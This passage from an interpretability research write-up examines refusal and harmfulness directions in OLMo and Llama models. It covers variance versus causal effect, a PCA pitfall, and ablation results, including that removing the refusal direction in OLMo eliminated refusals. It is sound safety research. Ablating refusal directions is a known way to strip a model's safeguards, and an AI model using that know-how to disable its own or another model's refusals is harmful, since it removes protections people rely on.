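The average was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. In 77% of the sets, the neutral version scored higher than the harmful one.

However, unlike the direction of Arditi and colleagues, this one came from pairs of reply phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", with activations averaged over all tokens. It also ranked prompts almost identically in base models, which have had no chat training and rarely refuse. The analysis did not measure whether the direction affects refusals.

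A factor's share of the variance also depends on how much the experimenter changes. Suppose that in a ten-word sentence, replacing a neutral word with a dangerous one raises that word's score by 3, while changing a command to a statement raises every word's score by 1. The average score rises by 0.3 for the change in content and by 1 for the change in register, so register accounts for about 11 times as much variance, even though the dangerous word produces the largest change in any single word's score.

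A follow-up extracted a direction from harmful and neutral pairs that contained only commands, and register still dominated, with 0.613 against 0.006 for content. The direction was the first principal component of the pair differences, and standard PCA first subtracts the average difference, which is what the harmful items have in common. Unless the analysis skipped that step, it removed the harm direction before looking for it, leaving only the ways the pairs differ from one another, such as chemistry versus software.

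The amount of variance a direction explains does not show whether a model uses it. In Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiment, the moral direction with the most variance had almost no effect on either score. The refusal direction ranked in the lowest tenth for variance among comparable random directions. A small difference between harmful and harmless commands can affect a model's behavior even when a large difference between commands and statements does not.

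Register could still be a confound in the standard contrast if the harmful set contains more commands than the harmless one, but it is unlikely to be the main component. Base models process grammar too, so a direction for register should already exist before chat training. Reblitz-Richardson applied the same contrast to OLMo before and after chat training, and the two directions had a cosine of only 0.155. Each had a split stability of 0.99, so noise does not explain the low cosine. The comparison is imperfect because the direction comes from a formatting token that may mean little to a base model. *harmfulness directions in olmo* also reports some continuity, since directions from late in the base model's training can steer the chat model, though much less effectively than later ones.

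### Which claims stand

The refusal direction causally affects refusal, but how specific its effect is varies between models. In OLMo, ablating the direction eliminated refusals and barely changed accuracy on moral judgements (0.73 compared with 0.75). In Llama, ablating it lowered that accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60, while random ablations left it at about 0.75. The directions for refusal and moral judgement had a cosine of only 0.08 in Llama, so a low cosine did not guarantee that ablation would spare related abilities.

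Several directions can produce refusals, and removing one does not eliminate every kind of refusal, so the claim that refusal has a unique mechanism does not hold. Refusals probably do share a component.

The standard direction mixes harm with too much else to be called a harm direction. The direction taken from the end of the instruction is a better candidate, because it can change a model's answer about harm as well as its refusals. This result did not replicate in Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers should confirm it separately for each model.

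A crossed experiment could separate the remaining explanations. Researchers could use a system prompt to instruct a model to decline all questions about gardening, so that it refuses a harmless question it would answer under another prompt. They could phrase these questions and a set of harmful requests both as commands and as statements of what the user wants. Activation along a refusal direction should change with the gardening rule, activation along a harm direction should not, and neither should change much with the phrasing.
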